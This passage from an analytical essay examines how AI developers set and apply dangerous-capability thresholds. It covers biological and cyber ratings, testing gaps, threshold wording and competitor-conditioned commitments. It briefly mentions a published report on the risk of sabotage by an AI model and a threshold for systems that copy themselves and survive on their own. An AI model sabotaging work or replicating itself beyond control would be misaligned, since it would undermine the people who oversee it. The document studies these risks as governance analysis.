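| June 2026 | Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and added safeguards for both | The model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but not enough for CB-2 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cyber | Internal tests and expert assessments meant that it could not rule this out |
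| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber | Further tests indicated that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
| October 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical in cyber and released it widely | It met the same threshold and kept Astra's protections |

In three of these cases, the company acted because it could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let a model launch with ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In Anthropic's trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people using only the internet. That was about half the fivefold uplift Anthropic had named as its level of concern, but it was too close for the company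 to dismiss the risk, so Anthropic acted at a level below its written threshold.

OpenAI also tightened its controls before reaching a final verdict. By 18 August it required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In the same post, it promised to revise its framework. In 2025 it had expected to revise it before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version when Terra came out.

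The release of Terra shows that the public can use even a system rated Critical if it has the safeguards that level requires. The levels are also coarse. OpenAI gives Astra and Terra the same rating, even though it recommends Astra over Terra for the most complex coding. Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per token, the unit of text that developers charge for. The lower price could lead to more attempted attacks, but a threshold based only on capability does not account for price.

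### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but the company cannot tell whether the model has passed it. In biology, the main example, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests alone are not enough to make a strong case that it is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

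The invented easy and hard tests from the discussion of test difficulty above produce such a zone. If the two tests make independent errors, the chance that a system is dangerous when it passes the easy one and fails the hard one is

(0.1 × 0.99 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 5%

About 56% of all systems would get this pair of results, so a developer could spend a long time in the zone even with two useful tests.

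A company does not have to resolve the doubt before it acts. If *p* is the chance that a system is dangerous, *L* is the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* is their cost, they are worth having when

p × L > c

If there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, safeguards are justified when the potential loss is more than about 19 times their cost. Weapons that could kill thousands of people would easily meet that condition. Persuading other companies and governments to act is harder. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

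The period of uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be much shorter in cyber than in biology, because evaluators can let a system attack a simulated network. OpenAI took 25 days to move Astra from "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating in cyber. In biology, Anthropic was still uncertain nine months after it launched Opus 4. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed".

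The automation of AI research raises similar problems. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for this capability, but reported that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

### What each model of ability recommends

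If harm plateaus as capability increases, a company needs only one capability threshold. It should set that threshold below the plateau, because harm is already rising there, and choose safeguards strong enough for the harm at the plateau. More capable systems would then need no stronger safeguards, unless they made the existing ones easier to evade.

A floor also suggests one main line, but the company should set it early. Safeguards well below the floor prevent almost no harm, while a system that passes the floor unnoticed could be very dangerous. A simple formula for the margin is

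margin = v × τ + z × σ

where *v* is the speed of progress, τ is the time needed to test systems and prepare safeguards, σ is the standard error of the ability measure, and *z* reflects how cautious the company wants to be. Suppose progress continues at 14 points a year on the Epoch index, preparation takes six months and the standard error is 3 points. For a 5% risk of being late because of measurement error, *z* is 1.64 and the margin is about 12 points, or ten months of progress.

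Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. The company removed the fixed buffer in October 2024 because evaluation methods could not be used to predict how large it should be. Anthropic had already failed to establish the buffer in one domain, but says it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. However, a smooth rise in capability does not guarantee a smooth rise in harm. If harm requires a minimum level of capability, a steadily improving system can still pass that level between two rounds of tests.

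Under the continuous model, safeguards should become stronger by degrees. Let *H* be the expected harm without safeguards and *s* their strength, where each unit of strength divides the harm by *e* (about 2.7) and costs *k*. The total cost is

H × e^(−s) + k × s

which is lowest when s = ln(H / k), provided that *H* is greater than *k*. Each tenfold increase in harm then calls for another 2.3 units of strength. When *H* is below *k*, safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent. Even a perfectly smooth harm curve therefore gives a level at which safeguards should begin, but that level depends on their cost and not on any jump in danger.

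Companies build safeguards in large pieces, so two levels can approximate a gradual increase. Adding a Critical level above High makes sense only if harm keeps growing beyond High. Otherwise, safeguards suited to a High system would be enough for every later one.

This does not mean that harm must grow smoothly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as ones that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical ones as opening unprecedented pathways. That description also fits two separate floors. Suppose novices become able to make known weapons at ability f₁, which adds harm h₁, and experts become able to make new ones at f₂, which adds harm h₂:

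| Ability | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Below f₁ | 0 |
| From f₁ to f₂ | h₁ |
| Above f₂ | h₁ + h₂ |

Two capability thresholds are enough if harm rises only at the thresholds and stays flat between them. If harm also rises between them, a system just below the Critical threshold will have safeguards that are too weak.

### How gaps in testing delay detection

A threshold is useful only if someone notices when a system crosses it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how long this might take. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assumed that a system's true level *y* rises over time. Testers see only the highest level that their tests have detected. If *r(u)* is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a crossing of a line at *T* is

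P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from T to y

If sensitivity *r* is constant, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−r(y − T)). This chance shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, and it shrinks faster when the tests are more sensitive.

Bova and colleagues compared strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive. They set the threshold at 5 and calculated the chance that a system would reach the top of the scale before testers detected that it had crossed the threshold.

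| Design of the tests | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | almost 0 | just under 10% |
| Much less sensitive above level 6 | about 10% | 40% |
| Line moved above the level where testing weakens | over 80% | over 80% |

When testers in the first row noticed the crossing, danger was already an average of 0.5 units past the line with strong testing and 1.5 with weak testing. The last row is the most worrying, because good tests at lower levels hardly help if the line is above the levels they cover. CB-2 may be closer to this situation than CB-1, since the biology trials described earlier tested novices, not expert teams working on new weapons.

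Setting the line lower gives testers more chances to notice a crossing. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6, reproduce the results in the table. With weak testing, moving the line from 5 to 3 then lowers the chance of missing the crossing from about 41% to

e^(−(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 15%

This supports leaving a margin, but the model overstates the case for a low threshold because it has no false alarms and ignores the burden of safeguards on harmless systems. Its numbers are illustrative, so they can help identify which gaps matter most but can't be used to estimate how likely a real company is to miss a crossing.

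### Whether indirect evidence favours "not crossed"

A critic could object that definitions such as CB-2 make it too easy to conclude that a system has not crossed the threshold. Because evaluators have to rely on proxy tasks, they need evidence about every part of making a weapon to conclude that a system has crossed it, so one weak or uncertain part is enough for them to conclude that it has not.

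The definition of CB-2 covers four stages: design, validation, formulation and dissemination. Suppose a system has all four abilities, and that evaluators have an independent 80% chance of confirming each one. They will confirm all four only

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of the time. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen.

However, the bias depends on who has to prove what. Under the 2025 rule that a model had to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, doubt about any of the four stages would have counted in favour of safeguards. Anthropic also chose to add protections for Mythos 5 without finding that the model had reached CB-2, but a company under more commercial pressure might not do so.

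The wording of a threshold also affects whether a model meets it. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it published its verdict on Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old definition concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that gives well-resourced attackers significant help could plausibly have met the old definition and can fall short of the new one. The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a particular result.

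One proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a trial can measure, such as how long people take to finish a step or how often an expert has to correct the system. The company would decide in advance which results trigger which safeguards. Partial evidence would then count in favour of action, and outsiders could check whether the company had kept its word.

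Anthropic has set precedents for warning levels. In 2024 it turned its threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatic safeguards. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research. However, OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. Warning levels will be useful only if each one leads to a specific action.

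Extra capability levels could also cause false alarms. A system that halves the time needed for one laboratory step could reach such a level but add little risk if hardly anyone can get the materials. The value of extra levels depends on how harm changes as capability grows. Under the continuous model, they help safeguards increase gradually with capability. Under the floor model, they allow safeguards to start before capability reaches the floor. If harm has already reached a plateau, they add work but no protection.

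### A fixed line as a commitment

There is a good argument for setting a clear threshold even if harm rises smoothly with capability. Delaying a release hurts a company immediately, while the extra danger from one slightly better model is small and uncertain. A company that compares each release only with the last one can accept a small increase in danger every time. Publishing a threshold in advance makes this harder, because crossing it without the promised safeguards is an obvious breach.

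Anthropic's experience partly supports this. The company had hoped that its policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own assessment, but it did put the safeguards in place in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary.

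A commitment is weaker if the company can change it when it becomes hard to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the promise to delay has depended partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. OpenAI likewise allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first determine that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

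Shared lines would reduce this problem. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it wants to base them partly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

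perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

A line on this scale would be a threshold on something close to general ability, and it could be set without anyone having to measure progress towards a weapon. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they help an attacker do, and a company could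 improve a model's reasoning without moving it closer to the line.
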